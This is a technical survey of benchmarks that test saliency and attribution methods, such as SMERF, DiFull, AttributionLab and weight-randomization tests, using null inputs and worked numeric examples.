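In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tested saliency methods on networks that combine information from several parts of an image. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses 64 × 64 pixel images with a black background. An image can contain the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and it may also contain a large box, a small box or both, which makes 12 kinds of image. The researchers labelled the images according to seven rules, trained a network on each rule, and tested it on new images of every kind that the rule covers. Accuracy on every kind was 100% for the two simple rules and at least 90% for the five complex ones.

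Under a simple rule, one object determines the label. For example, an image is positive if it contains the large box, regardless of the letter and the small box. The other objects make better null inputs than the objects in BAM, because Kim and colleagues checked that the network gives the right answer for every combination of objects. They count a map as successful if more than half of its total importance falls on the relevant objects.

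Most methods met this standard on average for simple rules, except the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and two closely related methods. Only a version of DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a baseline input, succeeded on every kind of image that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. But for every method, adding an irrelevant object took some importance away from the relevant one, even though the rule had not changed.

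The methods did worse on complex rules. No method succeeded on every kind of image under any complex rule, except that a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation did so under one. Under one of the complex rules, the small box determines the label if the large box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise. An image with only the large box and the letter B is therefore negative, and would be whatever the letter, so Kim and colleagues count any importance given to the letter as a mistake. Under this rule, 13 of 15 methods did worst on this kind of image.

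This may not all be a mistake, because the letter would determine the label if the large box were absent. Suppose the network outputs 1 for positive images and 0 for negative ones. The letter B alone gives 1, the large box alone gives 0, and both together give 0. If a blank image gives u, the Shapley rule assigns (1 − u)/2 to the letter and −(1 + u)/2 to the box. Ignoring signs, the letter gets a quarter of the total credit at u = ½ and half at u = 0. The labeling rule doesn't cover blank images, and none appear in training, so nobody knows u in advance. Some of the poor results for complex labeling rules may therefore reflect a disagreement about how to share credit.

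That explanation does not work for the simple rules, where the irrelevant objects should get no credit on any reasonable account. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell far short of the standard even for the simple rules.

### A null block that changes places

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the null input changes position between images. Each image has two 28 × 28 pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other block, the null input, contains a square with diagonal lines and is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

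Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and almost all their predictions stayed the same when Shah and colleagues set every pixel in the null block to zero. Yet the gradient highlighted the null block as well as the digit. In a second dataset, the digit was always on top, and the gradient highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues use the term "feature leakage" for the effect in the first dataset, where the gradient for one image also highlights places where the informative feature appears in other images.

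A simpler version of the task shows the mechanism. The input is ten numbers, all zero except for one of the first five, which is 1 or −1 and gives the label. The sum f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies every input correctly. If x₂ = 1, only x₂ contains the signal, but the gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers. Shah and colleagues proved that the same can happen in an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. If the noise is small, there is a classifier that separates the two classes by the widest possible margin and whose gradient has the same size in every block where the signal could appear and is zero in the other blocks.

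The gradient is right about x₁ in one sense. Setting x₁ to zero makes no difference, since it is already zero, but changing it to −3 flips the prediction, so the model does rely on x₁ over that range. Similarly, a network trained on BlockMNIST has to be sensitive to both blocks because the digit could be in either. Networks trained with the digit always on top don't have to be sensitive to the bottom block, and they were only about 55% accurate when the digit moved there. The gradient apparently reflected a real difference between the networks, but the bright pixels in a gradient map do not necessarily contain the evidence for a particular prediction.

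Consistent with this, the gradients of networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs highlighted only the digit, probably because the training had made the networks less sensitive to small changes in the null block.

### What the trained network actually uses

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that the designer chooses the data, but training determines what the network uses. The network may ignore the feature the designer had in mind. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues published a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal, and they treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on this dataset was also highly accurate when shown only the animals, so a map that highlighted the animals might have been correct.

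The network may also use a feature that was supposed to be null. Suppose s is 1 or −1 and determines the label, d is 1 or −1 at random, and the network computes f = 5s + d. The sign of f always gives the correct label, even if d is removed, so the network would pass all the accuracy checks described above. But f depends on d, and a method that gives d one sixth of the credit is correct.

The problem would be worse with f = 5s + 4.9d, which is also always right, although d deserves 49% of the credit. For a sum like this, perfect accuracy on every combination guarantees only that the informative feature deserves more than half, which is the standard for success in SMERF. Zhou and colleagues expect close to 100%, so part of SHAP's shortfall from that figure could reflect the model's real use of other features. Training tends to reduce a network's dependence on useless features, so a weight as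 large as 4.9 is unlikely, but the dependence may not disappear. The watermark in Clark and colleagues' experiment affected even a classifier that had never seen it in training.

A better check is to measure the raw score on each test image. In BAM, a tester could swap the dog for a cat, a chair and a grey patch in turn, record how much the scene network's score changes, and compare this with the effect of swapping the scene. The tester could then exclude images where swapping the dog changes the score substantially. This would still cover only the chosen swaps, but it would test the output that the saliency map is supposed to explain.

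Recent benchmarks deal with the objection in different ways. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some shapes are very small, to challenge methods that produce coarse maps. The paper treats the outline of the shape as the correct explanation, on the reasonable but unproven assumption that the network relies on the shape.

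*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests attribution methods on tables with 20 columns. In one task, the label depends on five columns and the other 15 are pure noise. The benchmark takes the correct scores from the formula that generated the labels, but the methods are explaining a network with about 112,000 weights, trained for 200 passes through 4,000 rows. Such a network can easily pick up accidental patterns in the noise columns, and a method would then be right to give those columns some credit. The benchmark uses only the rows that the network classifies correctly, about 921 of the 1,000 test rows. This probably helps, but f = 5s + d also classifies every row correctly, even though its output depends on d.

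Another difficulty is that an input can matter in one case and not in another, like the letter in SMERF. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises several benchmarks for tabular data for defining importance across the whole dataset without providing correct scores for individual rows.

*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial data with handcrafted models instead of trained ones. It justifies this by the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Correct scores derived from the data are therefore trustworthy only if the designer also specifies the model. With a handcrafted model, the designer can read off exactly which inputs affect the output. However, the model may be much tidier than a trained network, so a method that works on it could still fail on the networks people want to explain.

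## Inputs that cannot affect the output, and inputs found not to

A trained network may use an input even if the dataset makes that input useless for predicting the label. Researchers can control what the network uses more directly by cutting an input's connections to the output or by setting every weight by hand. Both methods determine in advance what the network can use. Researchers can also adjust an input until a trained network gives the same output with and without it, but this result is a measurement and may not hold beyond the cases they checked.

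### Four images that cannot affect one another

In the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, a tester arranges four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and feeds the whole grid to a classifier. The tester then makes a saliency map for one class, such as "dog", and measures how much of the importance falls on the dog's cell. If A⁺(p) is the positive score of pixel p, with negative scores counted as zero, the localization score is

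L = (sum of A⁺ over the target cell) / (sum of A⁺ over all four cells).

A map with all its importance in the dog's cell scores 1, a map split evenly between that cell and one other scores 0.5, and a uniform map scores 0.25. A blank map's score would require dividing by zero, so testers set it to 0. The formula includes a simple positive control, since a method has to put some importance in the dog's cell to do well.

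But Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that the other three cells are not null inputs. The classifier processes the whole grid, so every cell can affect every score. In one of their grids, two cells contain different breeds of dog, and the features of one dog influence the score for the other breed, so a map that highlights both dogs may be correct.

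Their stricter test, DiFull, passes each image separately through the convolutional layers and gives each its own classification head, the last part of the network, which turns detected patterns into class scores. The other three images therefore cannot affect the top left image's score. Rao and colleagues used two classifiers trained on ImageNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, and images that these networks classified with at least 99% confidence. They put images of the same class at the top left and bottom right, so a method that highlights everything typical of the class, whether or not the network uses it, would score about 0.5.

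The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were near perfect on DiFull. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected image cannot change the score. Grad-CAM highlighted both images of the repeated class.

A simplified grid shows why. Suppose a single internal pattern detector responds to dogs, and we want to explain the "dog" score of the top left image.

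| | Top left (dog) | Top right (bird) | Bottom left (car) | Bottom right (dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's activity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient of the top left score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activity × gradient, cell by cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM: activity × average gradient | ¼ | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

The gradient is zero in the three disconnected cells because changing them does not affect the score. Methods that pass the gradient back to the pixels keep those zeros. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, which gives ¼, then multiplies the detector's activity by this average everywhere. The average does not show which dog affected the score, so both dogs get the same importance and L is 0.5. Layer-CAM, a related method, avoids this problem by skipping the averaging.

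RISE, which covers the image with many random masks and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible, did poorly. This may be partly because a pixel with no effect scores about the average output over all masks, rather than zero. If that average is 0.4, a disconnected pixel should score about 0.4, and the localization formula counts all of it as a mistake. Subtracting the overall average from every pixel's score would be fairer to RISE, although the random choice of masks would still add noise.

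### How much a near-perfect score is worth

Gradient-based methods can hardly fail DiFull. The top left score depends on the top left image just as it would if the network had received only that image, so the gradient map is the ordinary map for that image, with the other three cells blank. Guided Backpropagation also passes, because no connections lead from the score back to the other cells, but its map of the top left image could still be little more than an outline of the dog.

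*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extends the earlier work to seven convolutional networks. It describes DiFull as a coarse check that a good method must pass. Passing does not show that a method is good, because nobody knows the correct scores inside the target cell.

The same gradient methods did little better than chance on GridPG when they scored individual pixels, probably in part because GridPG counts only positive scores. If two neighbouring pixels in the wrong cell score 5 and −5, their combined contribution is zero, but the formula adds 5 to the importance outside the target. Blurring a map averages out such pairs, and Rao and colleagues found that it raised the GridPG score of Integrated Gradients on VGG11 above Grad-CAM's. It also slightly lowered the method's DiFull score, because some importance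 spread over the borders between cells.

The comparison also depends on which part of the network a method explains. Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer, after most of the network's computation. When Rao and colleagues also applied gradient times input and Integrated Gradients to that layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM on GridPG. Grad-CAM's usual advantage on connected grids may therefore come more from the layer than from the method.

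### Does the altered network explain Grad-CAM's failure?

DiFull might be unfair to Grad-CAM because it changes how the network combines information. In an ordinary ResNet, the last convolutional layer feeds into an average over the whole image, so every position has the same gradient and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging the gradients. DiFull replaces the overall average with a separate one for each cell, which makes the gradients unequal.

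Rao and colleagues partly address this concern with a milder version, DiPart. It processes the grid as one image and separates only the classification heads, so a neighbouring image can still have some influence near the border. The results were very similar to those on DiFull. But DiPart also uses separate heads, so these results do not show that Grad-CAM would fail on a network left unaltered after training.

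Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network whose output cannot depend on part of the image. In their modified version of VGG16, the last convolutional layer produces grids of 14 by 14 cells, and the next layer has a separate weight for each position. They fixed the weights from the bottom nine rows at zero throughout training. Cells in the upper five rows still respond to some pixels further down, so only the bottom 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network correctly classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the blind strip.

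They tested eight methods from the Grad-CAM family on 200 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip. Half were composites of two photographs, and half were AI-generated pictures of one animal on top of another. For each map, they took the square root of the sum of the squared scores in the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map.

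| Method | Composites | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Score-CAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |

A uniform map would get √0.24, or about 0.49. Grad-CAM gave the blind strip less than that, but clearly more than the correct value of zero. Since the network had the blind strip throughout training, a late change to the architecture cannot explain this nonzero value.

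HiResCAM multiplies activity and gradient position by position, as in the third row of the grid table above, and it scored the blind strip zero. But its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, because it assigns zero to all nine disconnected rows and then enlarges the result. The blank region includes the 37% of the image directly above the blind strip, where pixels can affect the output but HiResCAM always scores them zero. A test of the blind strip alone would miss this error, but a positive control just above the strip would reveal it.

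Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM can make this mistake before any training. Their theorem covers a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and no connections from the lower half of its internal grid. If the layer has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at each position is at least c × ‖m‖, where ‖m‖ measures the brightness of the patch of image at that position and c is a positive number that is the same on both sides of the cut. This happens because Grad-CAM multiplies each filter's activity by a random weight that is as likely to be negative as positive, adds up the results, and keeps only positive totals. The average is therefore positive wherever the filters respond.

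This kind of failure matters most for networks that treat different parts of an image differently, such as Rao and colleagues' example of a model that learns to base its decisions on one fixed region. DiFull and the blind strip are weaker evidence against Grad-CAM for an ordinary ResNet, where the gradient at the last layer is the same at every position.

### Paths that cancel out

An input is null if no change to it affects the output. Cutting its connections makes it null, but an input can also be null while still connected, if the effects along its paths to the output always cancel. An attribution method may then follow one of those paths and assign the input importance.

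Rao and colleagues built such a case for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods pass the output back layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons that contributed. One common rule divides it only among neurons with positive contributions. LRP with this rule passed DiFull and was the best method on GridPG. The researchers then added a layer with two neurons that each sum the activity of the disconnected images. One passes the sum on with a positive sign and the other with a negative sign, so together they add nothing to the score.

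Suppose the target image contributes 2 to the next neuron, and the extra neurons contribute 100 and −100. The total is still 2, but the rule leaves out the −100 and divides the credit in proportion to 2 and 100, so 98% goes to images that cannot affect the score. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the importance moved to the disconnected images.

Gradients would not be affected, because they depend only on the function a network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and made it one of their axioms. Nobody would build these extra neurons in practice, and a trained network is unlikely to contain such an exact cancellation. But networks often add large positive and negative contributions, so the example is a reason to be careful with rules that drop the negative ones. It also shows that passing DiFull on one network does not guarantee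 passing it on another that computes the same function.

### Networks with weights set by hand

In DiFull, the tester knows which images are irrelevant but not how the network uses the relevant one. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set all of a network's weights by hand so that they would know the role of every pixel.

They first used a small example to show why designing the data is not enough. They trained a network on just two images, far fewer than any real benchmark uses. Each image had one shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, but when they showed it the shapes separately, it was always right about those near the edge and no better than chance on those in the centre.

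The main task in AttributionLab is to name the most common colour in an image, excluding the background. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). About half the pixels inside each patch also have the background colour, so null pixels are mixed in with relevant ones.

The network detects colours using ReLUs. For whole numbers, the function

G(x; i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

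equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting G(x; N) from G(x; N − 1) and applying another ReLU gives 1 only if x is exactly N. With N = 5, for example, the result is 0 − 0 = 0 at x = 4, 1 − 0 = 1 at x = 5, and 1 − 1 = 0 at x = 6. A pixel matches a target colour if its red, green and blue values all pass such a test. Further layers count the matching pixels, and each count becomes the raw score for one colour.

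The methods explain the softmax probability of the winning colour. Adding a pixel of that colour raises the probability, adding a pixel of another target colour lowers it, and background pixels have no effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the correct scores to 1, −1 and 0 respectively.

Precision is the share of a map's importance that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is the share of the relevant pixels' correct importance that the map recovers. Low precision indicates false positives. A method passes if its F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, is at least 0.5. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary. LIME, which first divides the image into segments, passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.6 with one way of dividing it, passes at both with a second, and fails at 0.5 with a third.

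Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background colour. They failed with a black baseline, which is the common default, and Integrated Gradients gave background pixels seemingly random positive and negative scores.

It is debatable whether these were false positives. Zhang and colleagues wanted to imitate trained networks' erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, so they added channels that respond to any colour that is neither a target nor the background. Black is such a colour, so changing a background pixel from dark grey to black can change the output, and the network relies on the pixel in that sense. Nonzero scores from a black baseline may correctly measure this effect. They are useless for explaining why the network chose orange over blue, but that is a problem with the choice of baseline.

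A second task supports this reading. The network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Black is the right baseline for this task, and Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and LRP were close to perfect on almost every image. Guided Backpropagation found most of the white pixels but also highlighted black pixels inside the patches, which are clear false positives because the network counts only white pixels.

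In the colour task, DeepSHAP located the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored signs, but failed when they tested the positive and negative pixels separately. They ran it with a black baseline, which may also explain some of these errors. Grad-CAM passed on the positive pixels, but they compared its map with a blurred version of the correct one to allow for its low resolution. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region sufficient to preserve the output, found the positive pixels but included many others.

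The tester knows for certain which pixels are null in AttributionLab, but the results may not apply to ordinary networks. The network is about as large as a small trained classifier, but its colour detector is extremely brittle. It counts a pixel as orange if the red, green and blue values are 255, 127 and 0, but not if the green value is 128. A trained classifier would normally treat these colours as the same. The detector is also awkward for gradients, because its response peaks sharply at a green value of 127 and falls in both directions, so no single slope describes it there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully resemble a trained one, and use the test to catch faulty methods and settings, not to rank methods.

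### Patches optimized to have no effect

Another approach is to leave a trained network unchanged and search for an input that does not affect a given output. Khakzar and colleagues started with an image of random noise and added two square patches. They optimized one patch to raise the score of class a, and the other to raise the score of class b without affecting the score of a. The second patch is therefore a null input for a.

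Writing S_a for the score of class a, they chose the pixels of the null patch to minimise

L_b + [S_a(both patches) − S_a(active patch)]² + [S_a(null patch) − S_a(noise)]².

The term L_b is small when the null patch strongly activates class b. This term prevents the trivial solution of a null patch that looks like the background. It also makes the patch conspicuous, so the control is hard to pass for a method that highlights whatever stands out. The first squared term penalises any effect of the null patch on S_a when the active patch is present, and the second penalises any such effect when the active patch is absent.

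Khakzar and colleagues generated 1,000 such images and scored each method by how much importance it gave to the null patch when explaining class a, with lower scores being better.

| Method | Importance of the null patch |
|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 |
| IBA | 0.211 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 |
| Gradient | 0.835 |
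| FullGrad | 1.00 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 |

IBA adds noise inside the network and keeps the regions that preserve the prediction. FullGrad combines gradients from every layer. The scores are supposed to be the null patch's share of total importance, but a share cannot exceed 1 unless negative scores offset some positive ones. The printed formula also has the active patch in the numerator, which would make higher scores better. The scores are easier to understand as the null patch's importance divided by the active patch's, so that 1 means the method gave both patches equal importance. The order of the methods is probably more reliable than the exact values.

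Resolution explains part of the ranking. Grad-CAM works on a deep layer, and Khakzar and colleagues say it is not comparable with methods that score individual pixels. When they applied Grad-CAM++ to earlier blocks of a ResNet instead of the last one, its score rose from 0.453 to between 0.815 and 0.906.

They also ran a test with a single patch that raised the score of class a and was null for class b. For each method, they calculated the correlation between how strongly the patch stood out in the maps for a and in the maps for b. The correlation was only 0.05 for Grad-CAM and 0.295 for IBA, while the other methods ranged from 0.68 to 0.98. Extremal Perturbation, the best method in the first test, had a correlation of 0.76. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that methods based on removal may settle on the only meaningful feature in the image even if it supports another class. Correlation is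 an imperfect measure here, because it can be high even if the patch stands out far less in the maps for b.

### The input independence rate

Yang and Kim, who built the BAM dataset of objects pasted into scenes, applied a similar idea to real photographs. They pasted a dog into a photograph of a scene and adjusted the dog's pixels until the network's raw scores were almost the same as without it. The procedure minimises the change in the scores and favours a large patch so that the dog doesn't disappear. It also keeps the pixel values in the valid range and close to their starting values, so the result still looks like a dog. In one example, the change in the raw scores had a size of 0.2, compared with 31.9 for the scores themselves.

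The input independence rate is the share of images in which the dog makes little difference to the saliency map. If g is the average importance of the region before the dog is added and g′ the average afterwards, an image counts as a success when

|g′ − g| / g < 0.1.

Yang and Kim chose 10% because they could see differences larger than that in some of the maps. In over 80% of images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the region much more importance after the dog was added. Yang and Kim suspect that this is partly because some methods, such as gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, multiply by the input.

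This test avoids the noise backgrounds of Khakzar and colleagues and works on any network whose gradients are available. But it has no positive control, so a map that never changes would pass on every image. Dividing by g makes the test stricter for methods that leave most of the image dark. If g is 0.010, an increase to 0.012 counts as a failure, although nobody would notice it.

### How null is an optimized patch?

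An optimized patch is null only as a whole, and its parts may still affect the output. Suppose the score is S = a + p − q, where a is the active patch and p and q are the two halves of the null patch, both equal to 3. Removing the whole null patch doesn't change S, whether or not a is present, so the patch passes both checks used by Khakzar and colleagues. But removing p alone lowers S by 3, and removing q alone raises it by 3. Gradient times input correctly assigns 3 to p and −3 to q.

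If the tester adds these scores, the patch correctly gets zero. But Yang and Kim keep only positive scores, so they would count the 3 and discard the −3. Maps that show the absolute value of the gradient have the same problem. Optimization could easily produce such a patch, because it changes thousands of pixels to make their combined effect disappear, without requiring each pixel's own effect to be zero. Some of the failures in both experiments may therefore be maps that correctly highlight pixels whose effects cancel out. This cannot happen in DiFull, where every part of a disconnected image is null.

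A related difficulty is that the gradient at an optimized dog can be large, because a slightly different dog would change the output. A method that measures sensitivity to small changes would then be right to highlight the dog. Yang and Kim explain that their procedure moves the image in a direction that keeps the output constant, but does not change the network. Training on scenes that all contain dogs, by contrast, can make the network less sensitive to dogs in general.

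Whether an input affects the output also depends on what replaces it. Khakzar and colleagues tested the effect of replacing a patch with noise, and Yang and Kim tested replacing a dog with the scenery behind it. Neither test covers replacing the region with black, the usual baseline for Integrated Gradients. If the dog and the scenery each add 4 to the score compared with black, swapping them has no effect, but a method with a black baseline should still give each of them 4.

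The noise background adds further doubt. Zhang and colleagues object that generated patches are unlike anything the network saw in training, and that nobody knows which parts of them contribute to the output. The optimization also doesn't guarantee that the null patches contribute nothing, although Khakzar and colleagues say it does. The squared terms only push the patches' effect towards zero, and the researchers had trouble balancing these terms against the goal of activating class b.

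Testers could reduce most of these doubts with more measurements. Dividing the null patch into quarters and removing every combination of them, with and without the active patch, takes 32 runs per image. Doing this with noise, grey and black as replacements would take fewer than 100 runs in total. The tester could then discard patches whose parts have a noticeable effect, and report the largest effect that remains.

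### Transformers

Almost all of these results come from convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead divides an image into small squares and uses a process called attention to let each square draw on information from the others. Rao and colleagues left transformers to future work, and Zhang and colleagues did not cover them either.

*DAVE* (2026) proposes an attribution method for vision transformers and uses GridPG as one of its tests. GridPG leaves all four images connected to the output, so a map that assigns importance to the wrong cell may still be correct. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, including several kinds of transformer, and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to other architectures. They measured properties such as localization, stability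 under small changes to the input, and computing time, but did not include a null input.

Their result is a good reason not to assume that the DiFull rankings hold for transformers. A version of DiFull for transformers should be easy to build, since passing the four images through the network separately would disconnect them just as completely. DiPart would be harder to adapt. In a standard vision transformer, every square can use information from all the others starting in the first layer, so separate classification heads alone would leave all four images connected.

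## Comparing maps from trained and randomized networks

Disconnecting or optimizing part of an image takes work, and only that part can serve as a control. A tester can instead leave the image unchanged and replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. No pixel then has any learned importance, so the whole image serves as the control.

A randomized network's output still changes when the pixels change, so the pixels are not null inputs. Suppose randomizing f = 3a + 0b gives f = −a + 2b. At a = 2 and b = 5, gradient times input gives scores of 6 and 0 before the change and −2 and 10 after it, and both pairs are right. So the random network's map should look different from the trained network's map, but it shouldn't be blank. A method that only showed the size of each input would give 2 and 5 both times. Those scores must be wrong for at least one of the two networks, and a tester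 can tell this without knowing the right scores for either.

### Random weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced this comparison as the parameter randomization test. In their main experiment, which they call cascading randomization, they randomized the weights of Inception v3 one block at a time, from the layer that outputs the class scores down to the layers that read the pixels. They made a new map after each of the 17 steps. In a second version, they randomized a single layer and kept the trained weights everywhere else, to find out which layers each method depends on. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

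The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation maps appeared not to change at all, however much of the network was random. Neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were mixed. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Whether these two methods pass therefore depends on how the tester measures the change, which is disputed.

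In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced part of the finding on Guided Backpropagation to a bug in the original code, which kept the maps identical even when the early layers were randomized. In their own tests, the maps still hardly changed when the later layers were randomized. The method therefore depends on some of what the network has learned, but hardly on the layers that turn detected patterns into a decision.

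### Shuffled labels

For the label randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. This removed the pattern a network would normally learn. They trained each network until its answers matched the shuffled labels for over 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorizing the images. On new images, it did no better than guessing. They then compared each network's saliency maps of test images with those from a network of the same design trained on the true labels.

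| Method | After randomizing weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, and breaks into separate patches |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object's shape remains | Signs change, but the object's shape remains |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes, except when early layers are random | Changes, but still marks most of the digit as positive |

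Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map is the same whether the network learned from the true diagnoses or the random ones, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

That argument works for identical maps but is less clear when the maps are only similar. Most background pixels are black in every digit image, so they cannot help a network memorize which image is which. Networks trained on shuffled labels and on true labels both have to rely on the ink, and a method that marks the ink for both may be right. The networks should differ in which strokes count for or against a class, so the change of sign in Integrated Gradients is arguably a better clue than the shape that remains.

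### What a failure rules out

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from these tests that a user should reject an explanation method if one of its invariances conflicts with the task. An invariance is a kind of change to the model or data that leaves the method's maps the same, and every method has some. Debugging a network involves finding faults in what it has learned, so a map that does not depend on the learned weights cannot help. Such a map also cannot help find outliers in the training data or explain what relationship the model learned between inputs and outputs. Adebayo and colleagues hoped the tests would lead to stricter evaluation, and did not offer them as a verdict on existing methods.

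Adebayo and colleagues also point out that a network's architecture carries information even without training. Researchers have used randomly initialized convolutional networks, each fitted only to a single picture, to remove noise from that picture, sharpen it and fill in missing parts. A map that doesn't depend on the weights could still show something about how the architecture processes images. Adebayo and colleagues would use such a map only where knowing the architecture is enough, which is seldom the case for someone who wants to know why a particular network classified a bird as a junco.

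### Why a random network can produce a recognizable picture

A linear model, f(x) = w · x, is the simplest case. Its gradient is w everywhere, so random weights produce a map of pure noise. Integrated Gradients averages this same w all the way from the baseline x′ to the input, so

IG = (x − x′) × w, pixel by pixel.

Adebayo and colleagues print a formula that gives half this amount, because they mistakenly include an extra α in the integral and ∫₀¹ α dα = ½. For f = 3a at a = 2, with a baseline of 0, the output rises by 6, so completeness requires a score of 6, but their formula gives 3. The error doesn't affect their argument, because they rescale every map before comparing it.

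With a black baseline and random w, each pixel's score is its brightness times a random number, so the map looks like a noisy copy of the image. The scores are still correct, because turning a bright pixel black changes the output of a random linear model more, on average, than turning a nearly black pixel black. The visible bird in the Integrated Gradients maps is therefore a poor reason to fail the method, but it does show why the maps shouldn't be judged by eye.

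The plain gradient has no such factor of brightness, yet its maps can still show edges. In Adebayo and colleagues' example of a network with a single 3 × 3 filter w, the output is the sum of the ReLUs at every position:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the ReLU at position (i, j) is on and 0 if it is off. A pixel affects only the nine positions whose filter window covers it, and it affects each of them through one of the nine weights, provided the ReLU there is on. Its gradient is therefore

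∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m each running from −1 to 1.

The sum contains the on-off pattern of the nearby ReLUs but not the pixel's brightness.

The same thing happens in one dimension, where the arithmetic is easier to follow. This example uses eight pixels from the middle of a long row that is dark on the left and bright on the right. The filter's response at each position is the pixel's value, plus twice its left neighbour's value, minus twice its right neighbour's value.

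| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter response | 1 | 1 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| ReLU on (1) or off (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient with every weight's sign reversed | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is the same throughout both flat areas, even though one is five times as bright as the other. It differs only at pixels 3 to 6, around the edge. Reversing the sign of every weight gives a very different filter and changes the values, but the map still stands out at the same four pixels. A viewer who compared only where the two maps stand out would think they showed the same thing.

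These gradients are correct too, because both networks do respond differently to small changes near an edge than to small changes elsewhere. A convolutional network can be sensitive to edges without having learned anything, so edges in its saliency map are not evidence of learning.

### Why Guided Backpropagation barely changes

Two years before the randomization tests, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, studied a family of backward passes, one of which uses the same rule as Guided Backpropagation. Such a pass needs the neuron to be explained and a record from the forward pass. The record lists which ReLUs were on and, for each max-pooling step, which of several neighbouring values was the largest and was therefore kept.

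Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the record fixed and started the backward pass from the most active neuron, then from another chosen at random, and then from a random positive mixture of all the neurons. The resulting pictures barely differed, especially when the backward pass started from deep layers. The record alone contains a great deal of information about where things are in the image. They compare the record to phase in a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into waves. If you scramble the strengths of the waves but keep their positions, the edges of the picture remain recognizable.

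They report the same lack of selectivity for the ordinary gradient, but they judged this by eye on a few images, and a later measurement contradicts it. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The two maps differed much more for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation, whether the network was trained or random.

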